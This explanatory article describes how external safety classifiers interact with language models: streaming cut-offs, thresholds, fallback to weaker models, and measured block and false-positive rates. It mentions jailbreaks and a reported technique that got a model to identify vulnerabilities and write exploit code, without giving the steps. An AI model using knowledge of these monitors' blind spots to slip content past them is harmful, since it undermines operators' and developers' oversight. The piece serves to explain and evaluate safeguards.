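# When a language model agrees to help and an external filter blocks the answer

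## What does it mean for a model and its filter to disagree?

An AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT is built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes its replies one small piece at a time. The company that runs the assistant usually adds other software, some of which checks what users send and what the model writes. An *external filter* is any component outside the language model that can block, erase, replace or reroute a request or an answer (for example, to a different model). Many external filters are *safety classifiers*, trained models that score text for forbidden content.

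A *mismatch* is a case in which what the model produces, or would have produced, differs from what the external filter lets through. "Disagreement" is a loose word for this, since the two components never exchange arguments. The model produces text, and the filter judges it. The model often has no information about what the filter forbids or whether it has acted, so an assistant can agree to help and then stop halfway through, or give a wrong explanation for the filter's block.

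### The path of a request

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website, and a customer asks what a high potassium reading on a blood test means. The pharmacy is the *operator*, a business that builds a product on someone else's model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the same word in its constitution, a document on how the models should behave. The constitution names operators and users as the parties Claude should benefit. The pharmacy has already written instructions for the model, such as to answer questions about medicines and to recommend a doctor for anything urgent. Those instructions are part of the *context*, the text a model can read when it writes its next reply, including the earlier turns of the conversation.

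A filter then checks the customer's question. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes one such filter, which operators who use Amazon's cloud business can place around many different language models. The operator picks the policies, which can include word lists, denied topics and filters for sensitive information, and the service checks the input against all of them in parallel. If the input breaks one, the service discards the model's run and returns a *canned message*, a fixed text shown in place of an answer.

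A filter's input can include more than the user's latest message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic's classifiers also check stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block.

If the input passes, the language model writes an answer. Developers also train the model itself to decline some requests, so a second set of rules applies at this point. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies and also uses separate classifiers to detect unsafe inputs and outputs.

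A filter then checks the output. In the AWS arrangement, the service passes the answer unchanged, masks sensitive details in it, or replaces it with the canned message. Many assistants use *streaming*, showing an answer piece by piece while the model is still generating it, so the user may have read part of an answer before the filter stops it.

Real systems do not always keep these steps separate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes replacing separate input and output classifiers with a single one that evaluates an answer together with the request, because some harmful answers seem harmless on their own. The company's newest design begins with a probe, a small classifier that works on the language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes to produce its next word. The probe is still an external filter, because its result goes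 to the surrounding system and does not affect the text the model writes. Anthropic lists feeding classifier signals into the model's own writing as a direction for future research.

The interface comes last and determines what the user sees. In Anthropic's own apps, a block on one of its recent models often leads to *fallback*, in which the system passes the blocked request to another, usually less capable, model. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

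When an operator uses Claude through the API, the connection by which other programs call the model, fallback is off until the operator configures it, and the operator chooses the wording users see. In an earlier version of *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers, Anthropic warned that a block came with no refusal message and that developers had to supply one. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response can now name a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and include a short plain-language explanation, but both fields are empty when the block fits no named area.

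Several companies may own filters along this path. An operator who uses Claude through Amazon's service can add its own guardrail on top of Anthropic's classifiers. Google leaves more to the operator. Its *Safety settings* explains that the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. A customer of the pharmacy can't tell how many filters the question about potassium went through, or who owned them.

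### Refusals by the model and blocks by the filter

A *model-generated refusal* is one that the language model writes itself. If a user asks the pharmacy's assistant to produce a prescription, it might reply that it cannot, give a reason and explain how to see a doctor. The model writes that reply as it writes any other, with access to the whole conversation. A *filter block* occurs when the external filter intervenes, regardless of what the model would have written.

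The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases. When a classifier stops an answer during streaming, the field that records why the text stopped contains the word "refusal". When a request fails input validation or a copyright check, the API returns an error. When the model itself declines, the developer receives a standard text response. Developers can easily overlook a classifier's block because it arrives with the code for a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors will not detect it.

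Anthropic uses the word "refusal" both for what its classifiers do and for what its models write, and its guidance on the technical difference between them has varied. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, June 2026) told developers that the two are distinct but that both produce "refusal" in the same field. The current documentation, which is the better guide to present behaviour, lists the model's own refusals as plain text. If the policy area is present, a classifier acted, but a classifier may also have acted when it is missing.

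Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, returns an error if the filter rejects a prompt. If the filter stops an answer, the answer ends with the label "content_filter" (Microsoft, *Content filtering overview*). Google Cloud also distinguishes a blocked prompt from a response that the model generated and the filter then withheld.

All of these signals go to the developer's software. The user sees only what the interface displays, and a canned message saying "I can't help with that" looks the same as a short refusal from the model.

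### Willing or unwilling, passed or blocked

Here, a model is *willing* if it would write a real answer to a request when no filter intervened. The word describes behaviour and implies nothing about wishes. The model can be willing or unwilling, and the filter can allow or block, which gives four combinations.

| | **Filter passes** | **Filter blocks** |
|---|---|---|
| **Model willing** | A tenant asks for a polite letter to a landlord. The model writes it and the letter arrives. | A patient asks what a blood test result means. The model begins to explain and the filter stops the answer. |
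| **Model unwilling** | An employee asks for a forged doctor's note. The model declines in its own words and the refusal arrives. | Someone asks for a program to break into a former partner's email. The input check stops the request before the model can decline. |

The tenant's case is straightforward. With the forged note, the model decides to refuse, and the user sees that refusal along with any reason the model gives. The filter has judged only the refusal, so letting it through doesn't show whether the filter would have allowed a forged note. With the email program, both components lead to the same outcome, and the user loses at most an explanation. The mismatch is mainly in the blood test case, because the model would have given an answer and the user does not get it.

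When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with advanced abilities in biology, the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. It started broad because useful and dangerous biology can look alike. Makers of live vaccines, for instance, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August 2026. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), users should now meet far fewer blocks when interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology.

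The model and filter mismatch whenever the filter blocks an answer the model was willing to give, whether or not the block is a mistake. Some of these blocks are *false positives*, meaning that the policy was meant to allow the request, as in the example of the patient with the blood test. Others correctly stop a dangerous answer that a user has talked the model into giving. Telling the two apart requires knowing the policy, because a model may be willing to answer a request whether or not the policy allows it.

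It can also be hard to tell whether the model was willing to help. If the filter blocks a request at the input, there may be no answer to examine, and only running the same request without the filter would show what the model would have written. A block on the output leaves better evidence. AWS, for example, charges the operator for the answer the model wrote before the guardrail replaced it. Even then, someone would have to read the withheld text to be sure it was an answer and not a refusal. The "passes" column may also include answers that no filter checked, because Azure OpenAI lets requests through unfiltered when the filter is down or too slow.

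### The three forms a mismatch takes

The disagreement is most visible when the model agrees to help and starts answering, and the filter then cuts it off. The patient reads a sentence or two about potassium, and then the text stops, disappears or is replaced by a notice. The model would have kept writing, but to the patient the assistant appears to have changed its mind.

In another form of disagreement, the model cannot explain the block. When the patient asks, "Why did you stop?", the question goes to the language model, which did not make the decision and may have no record of it. Any reason it gives is a *self-report*, a model's statement about its own behaviour, limits or reasons, but this one is about something another component did.

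The remaining form is a hidden rule that users try to infer. They can see that something went wrong, but not which words or policy caused it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the subjects its biology classifier covers, including virology, toxicology and drug design. The list does not show which questions about a virus are permitted, and Anthropic describes these safeguards as intentionally broad. Sometimes the trigger is outside the user's question. One of Anthropic's policy areas covers prompts that ask the model to write out its internal reasoning, and the company advises developers to check their standing instructions and tool descriptions for such wording. If the wording is there, a user could rephrase a question many times without removing the cause.

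Knowing which category a filter applied may not help the user much. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on a Microsoft site, a developer building a chatbot reported that the filter had blocked a harmless French sentence. The sentence told an assistant to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or the informal word for "you". The error message gave the reason as "Sexual (medium)". This is one person's unverified account, but it shows how a user can be given a category with no visible connection to the text and so have no clue about what to change.

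### Why developers keep some rules outside the model

Developers could try to remove the mismatch by training every rule into the language model, but that might not be an improvement. They give reasons for keeping some rules in a separate component.

Companies can change a filter without retraining the model behind it. AWS automatically updates the models that power its guardrails, without any action from operators. When Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards on Fable 5, it rewrote the classifier's rules, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Launching with a very broad filter let Anthropic release Fable 5 for other uses while that work went on. It estimated that holding the model back would have delayed those uses by weeks or months. OpenAI points out that traditional classifiers still need retraining whenever a policy changes. It therefore built an internal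 tool, Safety Reasoner, which reads the written policy each time it judges a text, so staff can revise the policy in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier.

Developers also want a safeguard that does not depend on the language model's judgement. OpenAI calls its approach "defense in depth", meaning that one layer may catch what another misses. Anthropic supports the same approach with test results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In its tests, the first generation of its classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Most of the blocks behind that drop belong in the same cell of the table as the blood test, because the model agreed to help and the filter stopped the answer, but here the developer wants the two to disagree.

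The last reason is that a separate filter may leave the model's general reasoning undisturbed. In presenting its constitution for Claude, Anthropic argued that models should apply broad principles to new situations rather than follow specific rules mechanically, though it granted that specific rules can make a model more predictable. An instruction to send virology questions to a less capable model is one such rule. If a classifier enforces it, nobody has to train the language model to treat virology as suspect, which might affect its answers about vaccines or a child's fever. The link between Anthropic's stated aim and the use of a filter is an inference, though, and has less support than the other two reasons.

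## How does an answer get cut off after the model has agreed to help?

When the patient asks about a high potassium result, the model might begin with "Sure, I can explain that." It writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a streaming interface displays each token almost immediately. The opening contains nothing about potassium, so a safety classifier that checks answers has almost no content to score, and the opening reaches the screen.

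The classifier scores the text again as it grows. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a small classifier of this kind, which the company Astroware AI has released for anyone to use. After each token t of the answer, it produces a score:

p_t = P(unsafe | x, r_1, …, r_t)

Here x is the user's prompt and r_1 to r_t are the tokens of the answer so far. The score is the estimated probability that the answer so far is unsafe, given the prompt. The software around the model ends the stream when the score reaches a *threshold* that the developer has chosen. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, describes Anthropic's output classifier in the same way in its summary of how AI companies screen their traffic.

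The language model receives no signal that the software is about to end the run. It keeps producing tokens until then, so an answer can break off in the middle of a sentence.

### Why the evidence can come late

The first words of an answer often fit several different continuations. Lenin and colleagues give the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead into a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. They also describe a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs later. They use the term *onset* for the start of the passage that makes an answer unsafe. A classifier that stops the stream before the onset may interrupt an answer that would have stayed harmless. If it stops the stream after the onset, the user can already read everything between the two points.

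Much depends on the classifier's threshold. As an invented example, suppose the model's full answer about potassium would be 260 words long and, for simplicity, that the classifier scores it after each passage rather than after each token.

| The answer has just covered | Words on screen | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure, I can explain that." | 5 | 0.03 |
| What potassium does in the body | 35 | 0.08 |
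| How a badly handled blood sample can give a false high reading | 65 | 0.10 |
| What a very high level can do to the heartbeat | 90 | 0.56 |
| When to call a doctor | 115 | 0.38 |
| Medicines and supplements that raise potassium | 150 | 0.72 |
| How much of a supplement is too much | 180 | 0.86 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the stream stops after 90 words, just before the advice on when to call a doctor. With a threshold of 0.8, it stops after 180 words, so the patient also reads that advice and the passage on quantities that pushed the score up. The higher threshold is clearly better for this patient. But if an answer with the same scores were drifting towards instructions for poisoning someone, the lower threshold would be better, because the user would read only half as much of it. The developer has to choose one threshold before knowing which kind of answer the model will write.

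### How a score becomes a stop

One way to choose a filter's threshold is to decide how many harmless conversations it may stop. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of Anthropic's newer classifiers, adjusted every system it compared to refuse 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. *TRACE* (2026), which describes another streaming detector, allowed far more false alarms in one comparison. It used the threshold that caught the most harmful answers in a validation set while stopping at most 5 per cent of the harmless ones, and kept that threshold fixed for the test.

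A single threshold also reacts to brief spikes, such as the 0.56 in the table, so several designs require more evidence before they stop an answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a streaming classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team that flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) proposes stopping the answer once the classifier has judged a set number of tokens harmful, whether or not they are consecutive. A higher number allows for more false alarms but also lets more text through before the stop.

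Lenin and colleagues' system stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens both score at least 0.70. The higher limit catches short harmful answers, which may end before a run of high scores can build up, and the lower one catches gradual drift. Applied to the passages in the table, the rule would let the answer continue past the 0.56 and stop it after 180 words, when the consecutive scores of 0.72 and 0.86 appear. The system does not reverse a stop, even if the next sentence would have been harmless.

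The threshold may also depend on the subject. *PGuard* (2026), a design from Alibaba, uses the language model's internal activations, much like Anthropic's probe. It gives each token a separate score for each category of risk. Each category has its own thresholds for questions and answers, so a score that triggers a flag in one category may not in another. Developers can save computing time by having it report a score only once every few tokens. The application then decides whether to report, interrupt or steer a flagged answer.

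A filter can also stop an answer well before anything objectionable appears. Lenin and colleagues found one cause in the first version of their classifier. They tested it on 332 pairs of answers to the same prompt, where only one answer in each pair turned harmful partway through. The classifier stopped only the harmful answer in 13.9 per cent of pairs, both answers in 45.8 per cent and neither in 40.4 per cent. It never stopped the safe answer alone. On the harmful answers, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harmful text began. The researchers concluded that the classifier was largely responding to the prompt. Nearly 98 per cent of the unsafe answers in its training data had been harmful from the first token, so it could score well without learning to assess the answer.

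They then trained a copy on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts, and released an average of the original and the copy. The average was more accurate overall than the copy but worse at noticing when an answer turned harmful partway through. In an earlier round of this work, the average caught 47.6 per cent of such turns and the copy 72.6 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the test favours models trained on the corrective data, because the test set came from the same process. The first result is still a plausible explanation for some answers that stop right after "Sure", because the classifier may have been scoring the question rather than the answer.

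Other filters are designed to stop an answer early. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents a classifier that estimates how harmful the likely continuations of an answer are, given the prompt and the text so far. For an opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must", a detector that flags only explicit violations may still return "safe", while a forecasting classifier already gives a high score. Stopping early reduces how much harmful text the user sees, but when the forecast is wrong, the user is left with a partial answer that contains nothing harmful.

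### Checking during the stream or before it

If a developer withholds all of the text until the classifier has checked the complete answer, users never read part of an answer that the filter later rejects. However, they have to wait for the whole answer to be written and checked before they can read any of it. A streaming classifier can score one token while the language model writes the next, so it delays the answer only if it is slower than the model.

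Waiting for the complete answer appears to improve accuracy only modestly. Zhao and colleagues built one version of their filter that reads complete answers and a streaming version that scored about two points lower on average across their tests. Lenin and colleagues report that their streaming classifier matched the best complete-answer classifiers in their comparison, scoring 83.6 on a scale that combines missed harm and false alarms. The company was assessing its own product, and the researchers picked their thresholds using the same tests, but the score fell only to 83.3 when they chose the thresholds on one half of the data and measured on the other. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic chose a less accurate set-up for its first-generation output classifier because it made streaming simpler.

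When a filter detects unsafe text matters as much as whether it does. Zhao and colleagues asked people to mark the first sentence at which each of 813 answers became unsafe or controversial. The streaming classifier first raised an alarm within that sentence in nearly 86 per cent of cases. On samples that also included the model's written reasoning, which is less orderly than a finished answer, the classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67 per cent of the time. Both results are good for a filter, but 128 tokens is roughly a long paragraph, and a plain streaming interface would already have shown it to the user.

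Some designs fall between the two extremes. In *SentGuard* (2026), the classifier runs at the end of each sentence and releases or blocks the text it has checked, so it judges complete sentences with only a short delay. For operators who cannot accept any leak on the most serious subjects, Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of output. If the patient's screen lagged 30 words behind the model, a stop at 180 words would leave 150 on display, and the passage about quantities would never appear.

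A short delay also gives the system time to try again. Zhao and colleagues connected their classifier to a framework called CARE, which keeps a buffer of 40 tokens. When the classifier flags something, CARE goes back, steers the model towards a safer continuation and regenerates the text, up to five times. With a small Qwen model answering without written reasoning, the share of answers that another model rated safe rose from 47.5 to 85.7 per cent, and quality ratings also rose. The average wait was equivalent to about 70 extra tokens. A user might notice a pause but never learn that the filter had rejected an earlier draft.

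According to *Exstill*, OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse on GPT-5's reasoning models began with a fast classifier that identified the topic. A reasoning model then judged whether the user could see the response, so OpenAI seems to have withheld at least some answers until that model had judged them.

### What the user sees

In the simplest case, the partial text is left in place. Anthropic's API does this in the responses it sends to the developer's software. Anthropic's documentation shows a response whose entire text is "Hello..", followed by the stop reason "refusal", the category "cyber" and the explanation "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the stop reason is null when a stream begins and is set only in a later event. The operator's program therefore receives part of an answer, and may display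 it, before it can detect that a classifier has intervened.

In Managed Agents, a separate Anthropic product for running agents, the object that holds the category and explanation can be null on a refused turn, and the stop reason can be "end_turn", which normally marks a finished answer. Anthropic tells developers to check both the object and the stop reason for the word "refusal". A program that checks only one of them could treat a blocked turn as complete.

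The API also stops an answer that reaches its maximum length, which can leave half a sentence on the screen. The developer can tell this apart from a classifier block because the stop reason for a length limit is "max_tokens". Anthropic supplies sample code that adds a notice to answers cut short by length. Unless the operator writes a similar notice for classifier blocks, the patient can't tell whether the answer reached the length limit or a classifier blocked it as dangerous.

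In other products, the whole answer disappears. Writers who used Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out Google's Gemini models, began to report this in March 2026. In the first post of the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a user who had written stories on the site for more than a year said the filter used to stop an answer at the point of the violation and leave the earlier text in place. Now, the user said, the model would write for a while, then the words "Content blocked" would appear and the entire answer would vanish. Another participant dated the change to 10 or 11 March.

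The examples in the thread are often mild. One user said the model had fully answered a prompt about a child eating ice cream in a café with his mother, and then a warning replaced the answer. Another recorded the screen while the model wrote a scene in which a hero frees a young man from an electronic collar, and the recording showed the text vanishing just after the words "He is free". Someone else posted an example of the older behaviour, a fantasy battle that stopped in the middle of a word with everything before it intact. Writers preferred the older behaviour because they could revise the scene or continue from where it stopped. Blocked answers also counted against their usage limits, and one participant reported five failed attempts at the same text.

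These are users' accounts, and nobody has verified them independently. Google has said little about the matter. In an early reply, someone whom other participants took to be Google's Logan Kilpatrick reported not having seen the change, asked for a screen recording and added that in general it "seems to be working as intended". Users later quoted Kilpatrick as saying that the safety settings visible in AI Studio were very old filters kept as a fallback for early versions of Gemini. If so, some other filter was probably erasing the answers, which would explain why users found that changing the settings had little effect. Neither statement confirms that Google changed how the filter treats text already on display. Programmers had earlier complained that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, cut answers off in the middle of the code.

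A canned message may replace the answer, and its wording can suggest the wrong cause. A user of the assistant from Kagi, a search company that offers models from several developers, asked about a supposed test of a person's "true age" involving a chamber full of mosquitoes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had begun to answer when the text vanished and was replaced by a notice that "the input prompt triggers the content policy of the upstream provider", with a request to change the prompt. The user resent the same prompt and received an answer.

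According to the notice, the input caused the block, yet the same input passed on the second attempt. The most natural explanation is that a classifier flagged the answer, since the model writes a somewhat different one each time, and that Kagi showed a standard message for every kind of block. Alternatively, a check on the input may still have been running when the answer began, and its result may have varied between attempts. The user's account is not enough to determine which of these happened. The example in Anthropic's documentation is similarly ambiguous, because the explanation refers to a declined "request" even though the response already contains some of the model's text.

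Finally, another model may take over. In Anthropic's apps, certain biology requests fall back from Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. Anthropic says the less capable model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. For cybersecurity requests, the replacement can be Opus 4.8, whose own safeguards may block the request again. If a classifier detects an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, the app blocks the request without switching to another model.

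If the filter blocks an answer partway through, Anthropic charges the user for the input and the tokens already streamed, and charges separately for the replacement model's answer. A block before any output is free if the cybersecurity classifier caused it, but Anthropic charges for one that concerns biology, extraction of the model's reasoning or the development of advanced language models, the categories where it says its false positive rates are lowest.

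### When the trigger is text the user never typed

Anthropic's classifiers check files and other material that the model reads, as well as the question and the answer. Suppose the patient uploads a ten-page hospital report and asks only what the potassium figure means. If page seven describes a toxicology test, that page may trigger the classifier, and the patient's simple question about potassium will fail.

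Rewording the question would not help, because the report would still be part of the conversation. Anthropic similarly warns that, after a model switch, the same safeguards may intervene again if the user returns to the more capable model while the original request remains in the conversation. The company suggests editing the earlier message, which often works when that message contains the trigger. If the trigger is in a file or a stored memory, the user would have to remove that too.

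Classifiers differ in how much of this material they use. HaloGuard 2.0 scores only the answer, using the user's prompt as context, so a retrieved document affects the score only if the answer repeats some of the document's text. OpenAI's biological safeguards, as *Exstill* describes them, also scan tool calls, the instructions a model sends to other programs such as a search engine. A filter could therefore react to a search that the user neither requested nor saw. *PGuard* uses activations that combine the text and images in the conversation, so a photograph of a medicine bottle could raise the score as easily as a sentence about one.

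## How often does a filter block what the model was willing to do?

Measuring this directly would require rerunning a large sample of blocked requests without the filter and counting how many the model answers. Published rates instead measure things like how often a filter acts at all or how often it acts on harmless text. Most are for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with a wider margin of caution than any of its earlier models, so they are a poor guide to AI assistants in general.

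### Sessions and single requests

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. It also said that, according to "early data", more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback. Since the announcement came out on launch day, the data presumably came from testing or early access and not from the general public.

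A session with one fallback counts the same as a session with twenty. In *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Heloir Yan points out that a 5 per cent rate is comfortable for someone asking questions in a chat but means something different for an agent working alone for eight hours.

The press has also reported a much lower figure, 0.05 per cent of queries, which is not in Anthropic's launch announcement. It appears to come from Anthropic's research on earlier classifiers, which covered a narrower range of subjects, so it does not show how often Fable 5's filters act. A separate Anthropic estimate of 0.03 per cent of traffic, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, concerned safeguards that would have weakened answers without telling the user.

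A rate per query and a rate per session can look very different even when they describe the same filter. If p is the chance that the filter wrongly blocks one exchange, the chance of getting through that exchange is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n independent exchanges is that number multiplied by itself n times, so:

P(at least one false block) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.05 per cent and n = 100, an agent would have about a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one false block. If it made 1,000 such requests, the chance would be 39 per cent.

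The two figures could therefore both be true of one filter if every session had about 100 exchanges. Many sessions are probably much shorter. If every session had ten exchanges, a 5 per cent session rate would mean the filter blocked about 0.5 per cent of exchanges, ten times the press figure.

In real conversations, the risk of a block depends on earlier exchanges. A hospital report that triggers one block, for instance, is likely to trigger another when the patient asks the next question. The formula doesn't account for this, because it uses the same risk for every exchange.

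People also differ in what they ask about, so the average block rate can be low even when one group is blocked often. Suppose that one user in 100 is a biology student whose questions the filter wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the time, and that the other 99 are never blocked. The average is still 0.05 per cent of exchanges. Over 100 exchanges, the student has a 99.4 per cent chance of at least one block if the blocks are independent. Across all users, only about 1 per cent of conversations of that length contain a block, compared with the 4.9 per cent that the formula gives when everyone faces the same risk.

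### Which subjects the filter blocks

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before launch with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 switched on, and found that most fallbacks came on science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected results from several other testers, including the team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal test with no named author, gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions. Artificial Analysis later tested the successor, Fable 5.1.

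| Who measured | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5 sessions in which the safeguards triggered | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Practical work tasks with a fallback | 2% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks with a fallback, across ten tests | about 8% |
| Artificial Analysis | Questions with a fallback on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks that Fable 5 refused or handed over | about 35% |
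| *False-Positive Measurement* | Harmless exam questions blocked | 36% (43 of 120) |
| Artificial Analysis | Fable 5.1's output tokens that came from a fallback model | about 4% |

The higher rates are consistent with Anthropic's, because these tests contain far more advanced science than ordinary use does. The last row does not show that Fable 5.1 halved the 8 per cent rate, because a fallback model that takes over one very long task could write more tokens than one that answers dozens of short questions.

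Vals AI, another testing company, produced the clearest example of an overall average that obscures the results in one field. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a high rate of refusals through the API, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions, and the DeepLearning.AI article puts that rate at nearly 100 per cent. Vals AI scored the model in two ways, first letting Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused and then counting every refusal as a failure. The overall score barely changed, falling from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. That second drop is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37 per cent of the set.

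The informal test used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Fable 5 blocked none of the questions on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. It blocked 8 of 15 in college medicine, 9 in college chemistry, 11 in virology and all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. With so few questions, the gap between biology and virology is weak evidence that the filter blocked schoolwork more readily than research topics. The gap between those two subjects and mathematics or philosophy is much less likely to be due to chance.

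The same test recorded no blocks on 15 computer security questions, although Vals AI had reported heavy refusals in that field. According to the test's write-up, the filter may target code and practical operations rather than concepts, which would fit both results. The sample is also too small to rule out occasional blocks. A filter that stopped 5 per cent of such questions would let 15 in a row through almost half the time.

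How often a filter blocks harmless questions depends on their difficulty as well as their subject. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that Anthropic's first-generation classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26.05 per cent of those in GPQA, a harder exam. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of technical material. Among classifiers equally resistant to jailbreaks, larger ones generally made fewer of these mistakes. That explanation doesn't fit Fable 5 as well, because its filter blocked 9 of 15 college chemistry questions from MMLU and Anthropic had made that filter broad on purpose.

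### How the rates moved during 2026

Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters several times within three months, so a block rate measured on one date may not hold on another. The first change made the cybersecurity filter stricter, after researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of this, it placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

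Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that an update to its biology filter had reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85 per cent in its own testing. The percentage does not show how common those fallbacks were before the update, or how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. Anthropic said that the filter would still block professional biology research.

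LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Fable 5.1 after the model's release in September. It recorded refusals on all of its long tasks and on nearly all the tasks in its biosecurity and therapeutics tests. The August update probably helped a patient asking about potassium far more than it helped a drug researcher.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 compares how often different models' filters block defensive cybersecurity work. The company sampled security-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out purely defensive sessions, such as those fixing a known flaw. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Claude Opus 5's. Any mistakes the language model made in picking sessions would carry over into the measured false-positive rate.

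### False positives and mismatches

None of these figures is a rate of mismatch. A mismatch depends on what the model would have done, while a false positive depends on what the policy was meant to allow. Suppose a filter blocks 50 out of 1,000 requests:

| Blocked requests | Number | Model would have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the policy allows | 30 | 29 |
| Requests the policy forbids | 20 | 5 |

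In this invented case, the filter blocks 5 per cent of all requests. Thirty of the blocked requests, or 3 per cent of all requests, are false positives because they were harmless. Thirty-four, or 3.4 per cent, are mismatches because the model would have answered them. Twenty-nine requests are in both groups. The other false positive is a harmless request that the model would have refused itself, and the other five mismatches are requests that the filter was right to block.

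The System Card reports how often the model itself refused in Anthropic's tests with the external filters off. Fable 5 refused 0.01 per cent of harmless requests about sensitive subjects through the API and 0.59 per cent in Anthropic's own app, where standing instructions make it more cautious. If the model behaves similarly on the requests that the filters wrongly block, it was willing to answer nearly all of them.

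The same tests included clearly harmful requests. Anthropic graded 94.67 per cent of Fable 5.1's responses to these requests through the API as harmless. In the rest, about one in 19, the model provided some of the help requested. In the app, 99.53 per cent of responses were graded harmless. Anthropic graded strictly, and some of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. Even so, a filter that correctly stopped one of those answers would be blocking help the model was willing to give. The prompts covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, so the percentages can't simply be applied to the biology and cybersecurity requests that Anthropic's filters are built to catch.

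The informal test with 120 exam questions comes closest to counting mismatches. The filter on Fable 5 blocked 43 of the questions, while Opus 4.8, a different model, answered all 120. Mythos 5 would have been a better comparison because it is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, but only approved organisations could use it. Fable 5 so rarely refuses harmless requests that it would very probably have answered the 43 blocked questions, which would make all of them mismatches.

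The filter blocked all 43 harmless exam questions, but how many of these blocks were false positives depends on the definition. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the "safety margin". *Redeploying Fable 5* counts blocks inside the margin as false positives, while the System Card defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block" and discusses the margin separately. All 43 are false positives under the first definition, but few or none are under the second, because the filter was doing what Anthropic had set it to do.

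The same distinction may explain why Anthropic reports some of its lowest false positive rates in biology, while LatchBio saw almost all of its therapeutics tasks refused. Both can be right if Anthropic intends to block that kind of work, because those refusals would not count as false positives. The underlying model is evidently willing to do much of it. Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, led on most of the life science tests that Anthropic reported, including tests of bioinformatics and protein design. A biologist using Fable 5.1 may therefore find that, on nearly every task, the filter blocks work the model was willing to do, even though the false positive rate is low.

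## What does the model see after a block?

Suppose the filter has stopped the answer about potassium after 90 words and the patient types, "Why did you stop?" A language model keeps no record between replies, so the application sends it the stored conversation and the latest message each time. Its answer about the block therefore depends on what the application stored.

The API returns the stop reason in a separate field, and an application may store only the text. If C is the stored conversation and q is the patient's question, the model's reply depends on C and q alone. Two interruptions with different causes can leave exactly the same text behind, and in that case:

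P(reply | C_filter, q) = P(reply | C_length, q)

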